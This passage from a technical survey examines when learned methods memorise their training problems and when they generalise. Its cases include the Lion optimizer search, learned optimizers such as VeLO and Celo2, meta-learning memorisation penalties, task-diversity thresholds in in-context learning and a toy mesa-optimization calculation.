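A few examples are enough partly because each one contains a lot of information. *MADIL* (2025), another description-length method for these puzzles, counts log₂ 10 bits for each cell, so a ten-by-ten grid takes about 332 bits, plus the bits for its dimensions. A rule can therefore be fairly long and still save space after two or three pairs. This was impossible in the string-editing tasks, where each example counted as 1.

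The formula doesn't count the network's weights, although each puzzle has its own set. Even at one bit per weight, these weights could store more than 200 ten-by-ten grids. The network's design limits such memorisation. It treats different colours, rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples largely alike, so information such as "blue means up" has to go into z, where the objective counts it. The result therefore depends on the design as well as on compression. The comparison with the image network can't show how much each contributed, because that network differed in both.

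The penalty on z could also be too strong. The solution to a puzzle about colouring boxes by position needed four of the 18 groups of numbers in z. In some runs, training removed all the information from one of the four, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer. Liao and Gu found that giving the second term more weight than the first worked well, though this departs from a strict count of bits.

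CompressARC's score is far below the current best. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the language model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The results of the 2026 ARC Prize competition came out on 4 December. The winning system solved 91.25% of the ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). CompressARC remains interesting because it learned from a single puzzle at a time, while the models behind these higher scores learned from far more data.

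### Artificial rules and real data

A preference for short programs is most useful when a short correct program exists. Hocquette and Cropper tested this by comparing the same objective functions with and without program length as a tie-breaker. The difference was statistically significant on artificial data but not on real-world data. When the search minimised mistakes, the tie-breaker raised accuracy by 1 percentage point on Zendo, a game about guessing a hidden rule, and lowered it by 4 points on data about Alzheimer's drugs. String editing was an exception among the real-world tasks, with gains of 1 to 3 points. Its programs often repeat a step, so a general solution is short.

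The successes in the other experiments fit this pattern, because people designed the formal languages, programming exercises and ARC puzzles with compact rules in mind, but an optimizer for real problems may have no equally compact form.

But noisy real-world data can also favour a length penalty. On the Alzheimer's data, where the tie-breaker did harm, the MDL cost had the highest accuracy of the seven costs, at 71%. It also beat the mistakes-only and tie-breaker costs on three datasets about chemicals and cancer. A tie-breaker can't drop a rule that fits a mislabelled example, because that would add a training mistake, but the MDL cost allows the mistake if the rule is long enough.

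The researchers draw different practical conclusions. Abudy and colleagues argue that better training methods can't make up for a bad objective: "taking the wrong objective and only partially minimizing it cannot make it right." Helmuth and colleagues advise PushGP users to simplify every evolved program, since this is much more likely to help than to hurt. Hocquette and Cropper warn that "minimising the size of hypotheses does not always reduce generalisation error". They recommend trying both the mistakes-only cost and the MDL cost when there are many positive examples. Choosing between the resulting programs requires data that neither search used.

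## Experiments on optimizers searched for or trained on small tasks

Training a large neural network can take weeks, so nobody can score thousands of candidate optimizers on such networks. Researchers instead score them on small, quick tasks and hope that the best ones will also work on large networks. This has worked surprisingly well in some cases and failed in others, so researchers can compare the cases to look for what separates them.

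### The search that found Lion

Chen and colleagues' search for Lion started from AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle it drew two at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered a single statement in the copy. The new program then replaced the oldest one in the population. The search scored each program by using it to train a small image or language model and measuring that model's performance on validation data. This usually took under 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. The target tasks could be over 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer chips.

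Good programs are rare in this space. The best of two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW, but the evolutionary search beat AdamW on the search task even when AdamW's settings were tuned four times as much.

A higher score on the small tasks did not always carry over to larger ones. Chen and colleagues tested the programs on a validation task about 500 times larger than the search task. The score on the larger task improved at first, then fell as meta-overfitting began, while the search score kept rising. Meta-overfitting began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another, and the second run found the better optimizer. Across 50 runs, it began early in half and much later in a long tail, and the later runs tended to produce programs that did better on the larger task.

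That pattern arises partly because a run that reaches its turning point later has had longer to improve. It also doesn't show how to delay the turning point. In practice, it is useful to run several searches and compare their programs on larger tasks. Chen and colleagues ran five searches, then another round starting from the best program, using about 3,000 TPU-days in total.

The search overfitted because the tasks stayed the same, even though every score came from data the small model had not trained on. Using tasks with less data also made the search more likely to find rules with better regularization, which helps the trained network avoid overfitting its own data.

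### From 21 statements to six

Chen and colleagues filtered the promising programs by what they call funnel selection. From a search task A, they made a task B ten times larger by enlarging the model and lengthening its training. Only programs that beat the baseline on B went on to task C, which was 100 times larger than A. This saved the compute needed to run the weaker programs on the larger tasks.

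They then simplified the programs that remained. The search had no length penalty and deliberately allowed statements with no effect, since a later mutation might make them useful. By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements were redundant. They first removed these with software, then removed statements that changed the output but made little difference to performance. Finally, they rearranged the rest by hand and rewrote it in a simpler equivalent form.

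The raw program behind Lion had 21 statements. The table groups them by what happened to them, renames some variables and rounds the constants. g is the gradient, w is the weights and lr is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program keeps m and v from one step to the next, and interp(x, y, a) means (1 − a)x + ay.

| Statements in the raw program | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| m = clip(m, lr); a = √0.627; b = sign(v); b = v − v; a = tanh(a); s = s²; lr = tan(1.457); lr = cos(a) | No effect on the output, so software removed them |
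| m = cosh(update) | Dropped, because the next step overwrites m before using it |
| g = clip(g, lr); g = arcsin(g) | Dropped, with no loss of quality |
| m = interp(g, v, 0.9) | Kept |
| s = m × m; s = √s; update = update / s | Replaced by a sign function, since a number divided by its absolute value is 1 or −1 |
| v = interp(g, m, 1.109) | Merged into a single running average |
| lr = lr × 0.0002; update = m × lr; wd = lr × 0.46; wd = wd × w; update = update + wd | Kept as the learning rate and weight decay, with adjustable strengths |

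The final version has six statements, which amount to three formulas:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradients determine only whether it goes up or down. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two.

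The simplification changed one of Lion's two constants, so that constant came partly from people and partly from the search. Chen and colleagues treat the constants 0.9 and 1.1 as equivalent to a single constant of 0.99. But the raw program has 1.109 instead of 1.1, and 0.9 × 1.109 is 0.9981. A running average with that constant has a memory more than five times as long as one with 0.99.

Chen and colleagues had an intuition that simpler programs would generalize better. They report no loss of quality from dropping the clipping and the arcsine, which is weaker evidence than the gain Helmuth and colleagues measured on evolved programs. They also tested a further simplification, using the same constant in both averages. An image model trained this way reached at most 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 80.8% for Lion and 80.1% for AdamW.

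### Lion in later comparisons

Lion clearly generalises beyond its search tasks, since it can train many kinds of network far larger than those in the search. Its advantage also grew with the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. Both search tasks used batches of 64, yet Lion beat AdamW by 2.5 percentage points on ImageNet at a batch size of about 32,000, so the gain wasn't simply a fit to the search's batch size. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on a very large data set, the models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam.

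Comparisons by other researchers have mostly concerned language models, with mixed results. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) reports that the team behind Sophia, a rival optimizer, found AdamW slightly better than Lion on a 355-million-parameter model. The paper suggests that researchers may get better results from their own optimizer because they know best how to tune it. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) names three other methods, AdEMAMix, D-Muon and MARS, as the reliable new alternatives to AdamW.

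In *PowerStep* (2026), Lion came close to AdamW on GPT-2-Medium and Qwen3-8B when it used the lower learning rate that Chen and colleagues recommend, but became unstable at AdamW's learning rate. In *OLion* (2026), a variant of Lion trained GPT-2 models faster than Lion, AdamW and Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer. The variant adds orthogonalization, a step borrowed from Muon that makes the directions in a matrix of updates about equally strong. The variant's inventors ran this comparison, so the concern about tuning applies here too.

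Lion's constants have transferred to new settings less well than its form. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that 0.99 consistently worked better than 0.9 in the formula for c. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that a model with 520 million parameters reached a loss of 3.268 with 0.9, but that training failed with 0.98. The two studies differed in their other settings, so the best constant evidently depends on them. Chen and colleagues themselves used different constants for language models.

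### How a trained network can memorise an optimum

Neural learned optimizers can learn shortcuts from their training problems too. Suppose the only training problem is to minimise f(θ) = (θ − 3)², starting from θ = 0. The network can solve it without using the gradient, by adding 3 to θ at the first step and nothing afterwards. On (θ − 5)² with the same starting point, it would still stop at 3 instead of reaching the minimum at 5.

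We could prevent this by making the update a fixed multiple of the gradient, but the rule could still overfit in a subtler way, by memorising the curvature of the training function. The gradient of f is 2(θ − 3), so subtracting half of it reaches the optimum in one step. The same rule solves (θ − 5)² because that function has the same curvature. On 3(θ − 5)², however, the gradient is three times as large at the same distance from the optimum, so the rule overshoots and the error doubles at every step.

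Random rescaling of the training problems works against both shortcuts. The optimizer trains on f(τθ) instead of f(θ), with a new random factor τ each time. In the example, the optimum moves to 3/τ and the curvature is multiplied by τ². With τ = 2, subtracting half the gradient triples the error at each step, and with τ = 0.1 it removes only 1% of the error. A rule that works for all these values has to adapt its step to the problem. But if the factors are all positive, the optimum still always lies to the right of zero, and a network could memorise that.

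Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues describe the same technique for neural networks in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (2025). They divide a network's initial weights by τ and multiply them by τ whenever the network uses them. The network's initial outputs stay the same, but it responds differently to training, so a few tasks can replace many.

Early work tried other ways to get transfer. Li and Malik tried to learn an optimizer that did not depend on the task, and described Andrychowicz and colleagues' method as aimed at particular tasks. But an optimizer that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on image-styling problems with 12,288 parameters also worked on problems with 49,152 parameters and different styles and images. In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) trained an optimizer on a collection of small, deliberately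 varied problems. It beat Adam on that collection and could also train two much larger image networks on ImageNet, though they claim this only for the first few thousand steps.

### From thousands of training tasks to four

VeLO, from 2022, was trained on a much wider variety of tasks, numbering in the thousands. Training took 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that this was about ten times the computing used to train the language model GPT-3. VeLO outperformed Adam on a wide variety of tasks, but failed to generalize to models with more than 600 million parameters.

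Later projects used far less computing and only four training tasks each:

| Optimizer | Training | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celo (2025) | Four image tasks, 24 GPU-hours | A varied set of unseen tasks | Better overall than 15 hand-written optimizers and VeLO |
| Celo2 (February 2026) | Four image tasks, 4.5 GPU-hours | Language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, ImageNet, Atari games | Better than tuned AdamW on language and ImageNet, level with it on Atari |
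| Celo2 trained with ELO (July 2026) | Four image tasks, under 7 GPU-hours | Language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, two ImageNet networks | Better than tuned AdamW throughout; better than Muon on the two smaller language models but not the largest |
| Gradient-history recombination (October 2026) | Four networks of under 10,000 parameters, 0.87 GPU-hours | Small language, image and graph models | Better than Adam at default settings on language and images, and on average on graphs |

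Celo combines a small network, which processes each weight of the target model separately and proposes an update, with a scheduler, which takes the loss and training progress and outputs a single number that scales all the updates. Moudgil and colleagues trained the update network first, froze it and then trained the scheduler. They found that this avoided meta-overfitting and gave better results than training both together.

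Celo did not generalize to large models, which *Celo2* attributes to the learned scheduler. Celo2 therefore removes the scheduler and lets the user set the step size. It also divides each update by its average size, so the learned network controls only the direction. The sign function in Lion similarly removes the update's original scale. The full version of Celo2 also uses Muon's orthogonalization, with Adam for parameters that do not form a matrix.

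The training tasks were to classify images from four standard collections, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, and each training run lasted at most 2,000 steps. The largest test, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, was about a million times larger than the training tasks. The ImageNet test ran for 50,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues generally tried seven learning rates for Celo2 and the baselines and reported the best, while VeLO set its own learning rate.

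*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a different way to train such optimizers. Normally each practice run starts from random weights, so most of the training covers the early steps, while failures tend to come later. ELO saves the state with the lowest loss in each run and can resume from there. It also trains the optimizer to imitate a hand-written one at first, then gradually shifts to reducing the loss. Celo2 trained with ELO reached a lower validation loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, ELO improved on the original Celo2, but Muon did best.

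Better optimization did not stop the trained networks from overfitting. When Huang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with the learned optimizers, the networks tended to overfit the images under settings that suited AdamW, and needed stronger augmentation (more random alterations to the training images). Results also depend on which loss the outer search minimizes. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer trained to reduce training loss did so quickly but gave poor test loss. Training it on validation loss instead lowered the test loss.

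The gradient-history optimizer of Choi and colleagues can only combine averages of past gradients. For each group of up to 256 parameters, the update is

Δθ = −(α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_H S_H)

S₁ to S_H are gradient averages over separate periods, and the network sets the coefficients α. On BERT-Tiny, a small language model, the validation loss was 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam. That gain depended on a longer gradient history than the optimizer was trained with, and with the original 63-step history the loss was 3.82. On GPT-Tiny, the loss improved only from 4.27 to 4.25, and a step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam when the learned optimizer handled all the parameters. On the image model, gradient descent with momentum, a much older method, did about as well as the learned optimizer.

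### Restrictions or more tasks?

These results suggest that restricting an optimizer's inputs and possible updates matters more than giving it many training tasks. The most striking evidence is that Celo2, trained only on small networks and tiny images, reached VeLO's final loss on the ImageNet test in about half as many steps. VeLO's training set had included ImageNet and vision transformers, the type of network used in that test. VeLO also did much worse than Celo2 on the Atari games.

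Earlier results suggest the same. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* reports very little overfitting to the training tasks, as expected from the optimizer's form. The network in *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (2021) adjusts the settings of an existing optimizer instead of changing the model's parameters directly. It outperformed Adam on every neural network task in the paper, including tasks with kinds of data absent from its training.

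Memorisation seems to be limited by what the optimizer can output rather than by how much it can store. Choi and colleagues' optimizer has 37,389 parameters, and its four training networks had fewer than 10,000 each, so it could store nearly all their final weights. But it has no direct way to use them, because every update has to be a combination of gradients from the current problem. A description-length penalty would count all 37,389 parameters without accounting for this restriction.

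Celo and Celo2 used the same kind of image tasks, but Celo2, which left the step size to the user and normalized the updates, did much better on large models. Celo2 also added orthogonalization and Adam, which could explain part of the improvement. But a version without either still trained GPT-2 stably, so the transfer didn't depend entirely on these hand-written parts.

There are still reasons to doubt that restrictions are the main cause. Choosing the best of seven learning rates gives Celo2 information about each test task that VeLO does not get. The count of four tasks also understates the variety of training problems, because random rescaling turns each task into a family of problems. Huang and colleagues drew the scaling factor τ from a range of 0.001 to 1,000. Their results also show that the training method matters, because ELO improved Celo2 without changing its network or adding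 tasks.

The evidence so far indicates that, with enough restrictions on the optimizer, four small tasks can be enough to learn an update rule that works on much larger models. A restricted optimizer might do even better with a thousand tasks. Testing this would require experiments that vary the number of tasks while keeping the design fixed.

### Short programs that model the function

Writing the learned part as a short program can also restrict it. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) studied this for functions that can practically be evaluated only a few times. Bayesian optimization, a common approach, fits a statistical model to the values known so far and uses it to choose the next point to try. The model relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two points are likely to be related. A kernel that suits the function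 gives better predictions from the same data.

Language-model agents wrote the kernels as programs. The search scored them on functions from five standard families, and the researchers chose the winner using new functions from the same families. They then tested it on six other families. They measured error with CRPS, which compares a predicted range of values with the true value. Lower scores are better.

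They examined one kernel closely, the dual warp–fold kernel from the first search. It keeps each coordinate almost unchanged but adds a folded copy, which rises to a peak near the middle of the range and falls again. Points on opposite sides of the middle, such as 0.2 and 0.825, can therefore get the same folded value. This encodes an assumption that functions are roughly symmetric about the middle.

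Suwandi and colleagues compared this program with FSBO, a method that trains a neural network on related problems to produce a kernel. The table shows the results with the network frozen after training and with further training on each new problem.

| Kernel | Training points | New functions, same families | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual warp–fold program | 518 | 0.540 | 0.601 |
| Network, frozen | 64,000 | 0.538 | 0.632 |
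| Network, trained further on each problem | 64,000 | – | 0.621 |
| Network, trained further on each problem | 518 | – | 0.662 |
| Matérn-5/2, a standard kernel | – | 0.551 | 0.612 |

With the same 518 points, the program was clearly better than the network. With 124 times as much data, the frozen network matched the program on familiar families. Its error on unseen families was higher than the program's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). A standard kernel also had a lower error than the network on unseen families, which suggests that the network overfitted to the training families. A safer conclusion is that the network needed about a hundred times as much data to roughly match the program.

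Even that comparison favours the program, because the 518 points don't count what the language models had learned before the search. All eleven families are standard test functions, so the models' training text probably included descriptions of them. The results also depended on the strength of the model. In seven searches with GPT-6 Astra, the selected kernels' error on unseen families was on average 8.3% lower than the standard kernel's, compared with 3% lower in seven searches with a group of three other models.

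The dual warp–fold program is short enough that Suwandi and colleagues could see that it assumes symmetry. They tested this assumption on 44 more functions, each over its usual range and over a smaller range with the optimum away from the middle. The program predicted better than the standard kernel in half of the 88 cases, including 16 of the 20 most symmetric but only 15 of the 44 with an off-centre range. It did somewhat better at the optimization itself, with a median improvement of 2.7%. On eight real data sets, each with two sample sizes, it won only 4 of 16 comparisons, or 11 when they refitted its settings to each data set.

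This is a milder form of the weakness that Kůdela found in published optimizers with a pull towards the centre. The kernel had learned a regularity that many standard test functions share, so testing it on held-out families did not expose the problem. The researchers also reflected the coordinates at random during training, but this could not expose the problem because reflection leaves a symmetric function unchanged.

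In another experiment, material from the training problems helped on new ones. The task was to predict the speed of enzyme reactions. The search used ten kinds of reaction, and the test used five others. The kernel selected from GPT-6 Astra's programs contains ten response curves built from the training reactions and models a new reaction as a combination of these curves and local variations. It reduced the error on all five unseen reactions, and its overall error was almost half that of a tuned standard kernel.

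## Experiments that vary how many problems are trained on

Some researchers have kept a system's design fixed and changed only the number or variety of its training tasks. Most of them used small neural networks that take a few solved examples of a task as input and then answer a new question about it. With enough training tasks, such a network can change from recalling those tasks to solving new ones. The number needed depends on the network's size, how long it trains, and whether the input reveals which task the network has been given.

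### When a network can ignore a task's examples

Rajendran and colleagues found that networks memorised image labels when each class always had the same label. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) explains more generally that a network can ignore a task's examples whenever a single function solves all the training tasks.

One of their experiments used pictures of objects turned by various angles. The network received 15 pictures of an object, labelled with their angles, and had to give the angle in another picture of it. Each object had its own zero position, so a network needed the examples to handle an unfamiliar object. But with only 50 training objects, a network could memorise every zero position and ignore the examples. Such a network also does well on new pictures of the same 50 objects, so the problem appears only when it is tested on new objects.

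Yin and colleagues call memorisation complete when

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

Here D is the task's examples, x is the new input, θ is the trained weights and ŷ is the prediction. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information is zero when the examples make no difference to the prediction for a given input and weights.

Shuffling labels between tasks prevents this, but it isn't always possible. For example, a system that suggests drugs from a patient's symptoms and medical history can't learn from randomly reassigned prescriptions. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) adds that designing tasks that contradict one another takes a lot of work and depends heavily on the problem.

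Memorisation also depends on whether the input identifies the task. In another experiment, the training tasks were sine curves with 20 different heights. Two standard methods easily learned to infer the height from a few points. When the input also included a code for the height, both methods memorised the codes and did badly on new curves.

### A penalty on part of the network

Yin and colleagues' remedy was to add a penalty to the training loss:

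β · KL(N(θ_μ, θ_σ) ‖ N(0, I))

Each weight is now drawn at random from a distribution with a learned mean and spread. The KL term, the same measure as in the PAC-Bayes bounds, is larger when the weights have to be precise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the weights that process an input without using the task's examples. Storing 50 zero positions in those weights therefore adds a large penalty, but the network can still learn from the examples in a complicated way.

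They tested this with two methods, MAML and CNP. MAML searches for starting weights that a few gradient steps on a task's examples can turn into a good network. CNP summarises the examples and gives the summary to the network as an extra input. The table shows results on new tasks, with one example per class for the two classification tests.

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
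| Rotated objects, MAML (squared error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Rotated objects, CNP (squared error) | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Handwritten characters, 20 classes, MAML (accuracy) | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five classes, MAML (accuracy) | 26.3% | 43.6% |

Yin and colleagues tested for memorisation by measuring accuracy on the training tasks before the network had adapted to their examples. On the handwritten characters, accuracy was 99.2% without the penalty, so the network had memorised nearly all the answers. The penalty reduced it to 5%, the same as guessing among 20 classes. On Mini-ImageNet, choosing the most similar labelled image gave 41.1%, which makes the gain there less impressive.

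Penalising all the weights worked much less well. On the rotated objects, CNP's error was still 7.73 with a similar penalty on every weight, and 6.86 with ordinary weight decay. A penalty on the length of a whole program has the same disadvantage, because it penalises the method as well as the stored answers.

Yin and colleagues also proved a PAC-Bayes bound that tightens with more tasks and more examples per task. But with 50 objects and 15 test pictures each, the bound allows a gap of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the KL term is zero. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

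### From recall to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training tasks. They made every task from the same collection of handwritten digits, each time multiplying the pixel values by a different random matrix and reshuffling the ten labels. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the label of the next image from a series of labelled ones. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement along the series came from the examples.

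Comparing the first and last predictions in a series distinguished three outcomes. With few training tasks, the network did well on them from the first image and didn't improve, because it had stored the tasks. With more tasks, it improved along the series, but only on training tasks, because it was using the examples to recognise which stored task it had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on new tasks, including ones made from pictures of clothing.

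The network also had to be large enough. An ordinary network that received only one image at a time could fit a number of training tasks roughly proportional to its size, but it never generalized to new tasks.

Adding tasks also made training harder and lengthened a plateau in which the loss could stay almost flat for about 35,000 steps before dropping sharply. Using the same label order for part of each batch removed the plateau. The network then memorised that order before learning the general method, so early memorisation is not always a bad sign.

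The learned method was general but not very accurate. After 99 examples, it labelled 62% of the clothing pictures correctly, but only 19% of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. VSML, an earlier method with more structure built into the network, reached 68% and 24%. This fits the evidence from learned optimizers that a suitable restriction can help even with many tasks.

All 8,192 tasks were variants of one data set, which makes them easy to generate but limits their variety. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) describes training on many small data sets from different fields instead, and also reports strong generalization across tasks.

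### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on problems for which they could calculate exactly what a model that had memorised the training problems would predict. Each problem is defined by a hidden list w of eight numbers. Each example pairs a random list x with the value y = w·x plus noise. The transformer sees up to 15 examples and predicts y for a new x. During training, w always came from a fixed set of M lists, and M differed between runs.

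If only the M training lists are possible, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them. List i has a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. If w can be any list drawn from a normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, which uses only the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

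X contains the example lists, y contains their values, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose each list has a single number, the training tasks have w = 1 and w = 3, and a new task has w = 2.5. With enough examples, the weighted average approaches 3, the nearest training value, while ridge regression approaches 2.5. Raventós and colleagues measured how far the transformer's predictions were from those of each of these two methods.

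With up to about 64 training lists, the transformer performed like the recall formula, so it did well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more lists, it gradually became more like ridge regression. The paper places the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ lists (16,384 and 32,768), because below it, further training on the same lists moved the predictions towards recall. Above it, further training moved them towards ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss.

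A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 lists. By a common approximation, the larger network has about 1.6 million weights and the smaller one about 200,000. At both thresholds, the lists contain one number for every 6 to 12 weights, which suggests that storage capacity matters. But making the larger network wider didn't change its threshold, so this ratio is not a general rule. Imprecise memory can't fully explain the results either, because the transformer still did better than the recall formula after Raventós and colleagues blurred the formula's stored lists by the amount that worked best on new tasks.

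The threshold roughly doubled each time the lists doubled in length, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. The number of training problems needed to cover all possible lists would grow exponentially with length. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade between how well a method fits the training tasks and how complex it is. Their formula gives the log odds that the network uses recall instead of the general method:

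γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower recall's average loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of recall and the general method, estimated by compressing each method's code and data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the network's predictions.

Recall has to store the training tasks, so K_M grows with their number while K_G stays the same. This is like the earlier comparison between a table and a general method, except that the benefit of memorising also grows with training time. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general method. Later, recall's better fit can outweigh that term, so a network may learn to solve new tasks and then lose that ability.

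The formula predicts that the switch back to recall comes at

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5 and ΔL stays the same, doubling the complexity term quadruples the delay before the switch. In their experiments, the delay did grow faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns. It predicted the networks' outputs well, including for numbers of tasks and training steps that they hadn't used to fit the constants, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula captured with a lower β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. But they acknowledge that the size of compressed code is only a rough guide to how hard a method is for a transformer to implement.

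Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller transformer for up to two million steps and found that, above the threshold number of tasks, it kept moving closer to ridge regression. By contrast, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards recall even with many tasks. The results they show for this come from the urn experiments, so the two findings may not conflict. Their formula also allows the general method to last. With enough training tasks, it makes nearly the same predictions as recall, so ΔL approaches zero and the switch to recall may never come.

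A set of problems large enough for a short run of optimizer training may therefore be too small for a long one. The meta-overfitting in the search for Lion was a similar reversal.

### Reinforcement-learning rules

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and an update rule determines how its experience changes its network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a learned update rule that was useful on Atari video games after training only on toy environments.

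*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a larger version. Many agents play different games while sharing one network that defines their update rule. The outer search adjusts this network to improve the agents' performance. Oh and colleagues trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside its training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set.

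The rules worked well in unfamiliar environments, including ones with very different observations and actions. Performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. Disco103 differs from Disco57 in several of these ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the number of environments contributed.

### Distance from the training problems

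The variety of problems can also change while their number stays the same. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) generated about seven million arithmetic programs with one input and up to six operations. A transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them.

They compared three training sets of a million programs each. They spread the programs in the structure set evenly over different forms of code, and those in the behaviour set over different shapes of output curve. For the mixed set, they sampled evenly from groups of programs with identical outputs, to vary both structure and behaviour. The table shows how often the first attempt was correct on new programs from each source.

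| Training set | Mixed test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The network trained on the behaviour set was most accurate on the behaviour test, and its accuracy was about two thirds lower on the other two. The network trained on the mixed set was almost equally accurate on all three tests, and on the structure test it was more accurate than the network trained on the set designed for that test.

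Voigt and colleagues also trained networks on programs near the centre of the range and tested them on programs further out. Accuracy stayed at 13.1% when the outer programs had unfamiliar behaviour, but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% when they had unfamiliar structure. Part of this drop may have occurred because programs with unusual structures are harder to write, even for a network trained on them. Training a network on both regions would have shown how much harder they are.

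On tests that differed from the training set, the programs the network got right were closer on average to a training program than the ones it got wrong. Voigt and colleagues interpret this as a loose form of retrieval, in which the network interpolates between programs it has seen. They suggest that the apparent reasoning of large language models on coding benchmarks is often interpolation too. Their experiments give little support for this, since the networks were small and wrote programs without intermediate reasoning.

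Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) studied distance with more practical problems in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training a model. Klein and colleagues ran six optimizers 30 times on each of 3,095 tasks and trained transformers to imitate the resulting 557,100 runs. They left task names out of the input to prevent overfitting. Information that identifies the task can make memorisation easy, as Yin and colleagues showed with sine curves.

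The largest transformer, with 80 million parameters, often came close to the original optimizers on new tasks with familiar settings and on a set of unfamiliar settings from TabRepo, one of the main sources of training tasks. It matched them less closely on mathematical test functions with unfamiliar settings. On forecasting tasks from a source absent from the training data, its runs resembled the original optimizers' runs less closely, but the final results were comparable.

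These tests don't show how many tasks are needed, because Klein and colleagues varied the size of the transformer and the amount of training text but not the number of tasks. The 3,095 tasks are also less varied than the total suggests, since two sources supplied 91% of them.

### Does variety favour search?

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a theoretical reason to expect varied tasks to favour programs that search for answers over programs that store responses. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose an outer search can supply P bits in total and has to prepare a program for N situations, each of which needs a different response. It can spend everything on tuning the responses, or spend f(x) bits on a search routine that supplies x bits in every situation. With the routine, each situation receives

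(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a routine that supplies 10 bits to each situation takes 500 bits to build. With 20 situations, each receives 50 bits from tuning alone and 35 with the routine. With 100 situations, each receives 10 bits from tuning alone and 15 with the routine. The routine is worth building when there are more than 50 situations.

The essay also argues that a preference for short programs favours programs that search. A list of turns through a maze gets longer as the maze grows, while a general path-finding program stays the same length. A strong enough preference for short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver from a single training maze. The essay describes its calculation as a toy model and reports no experiments.

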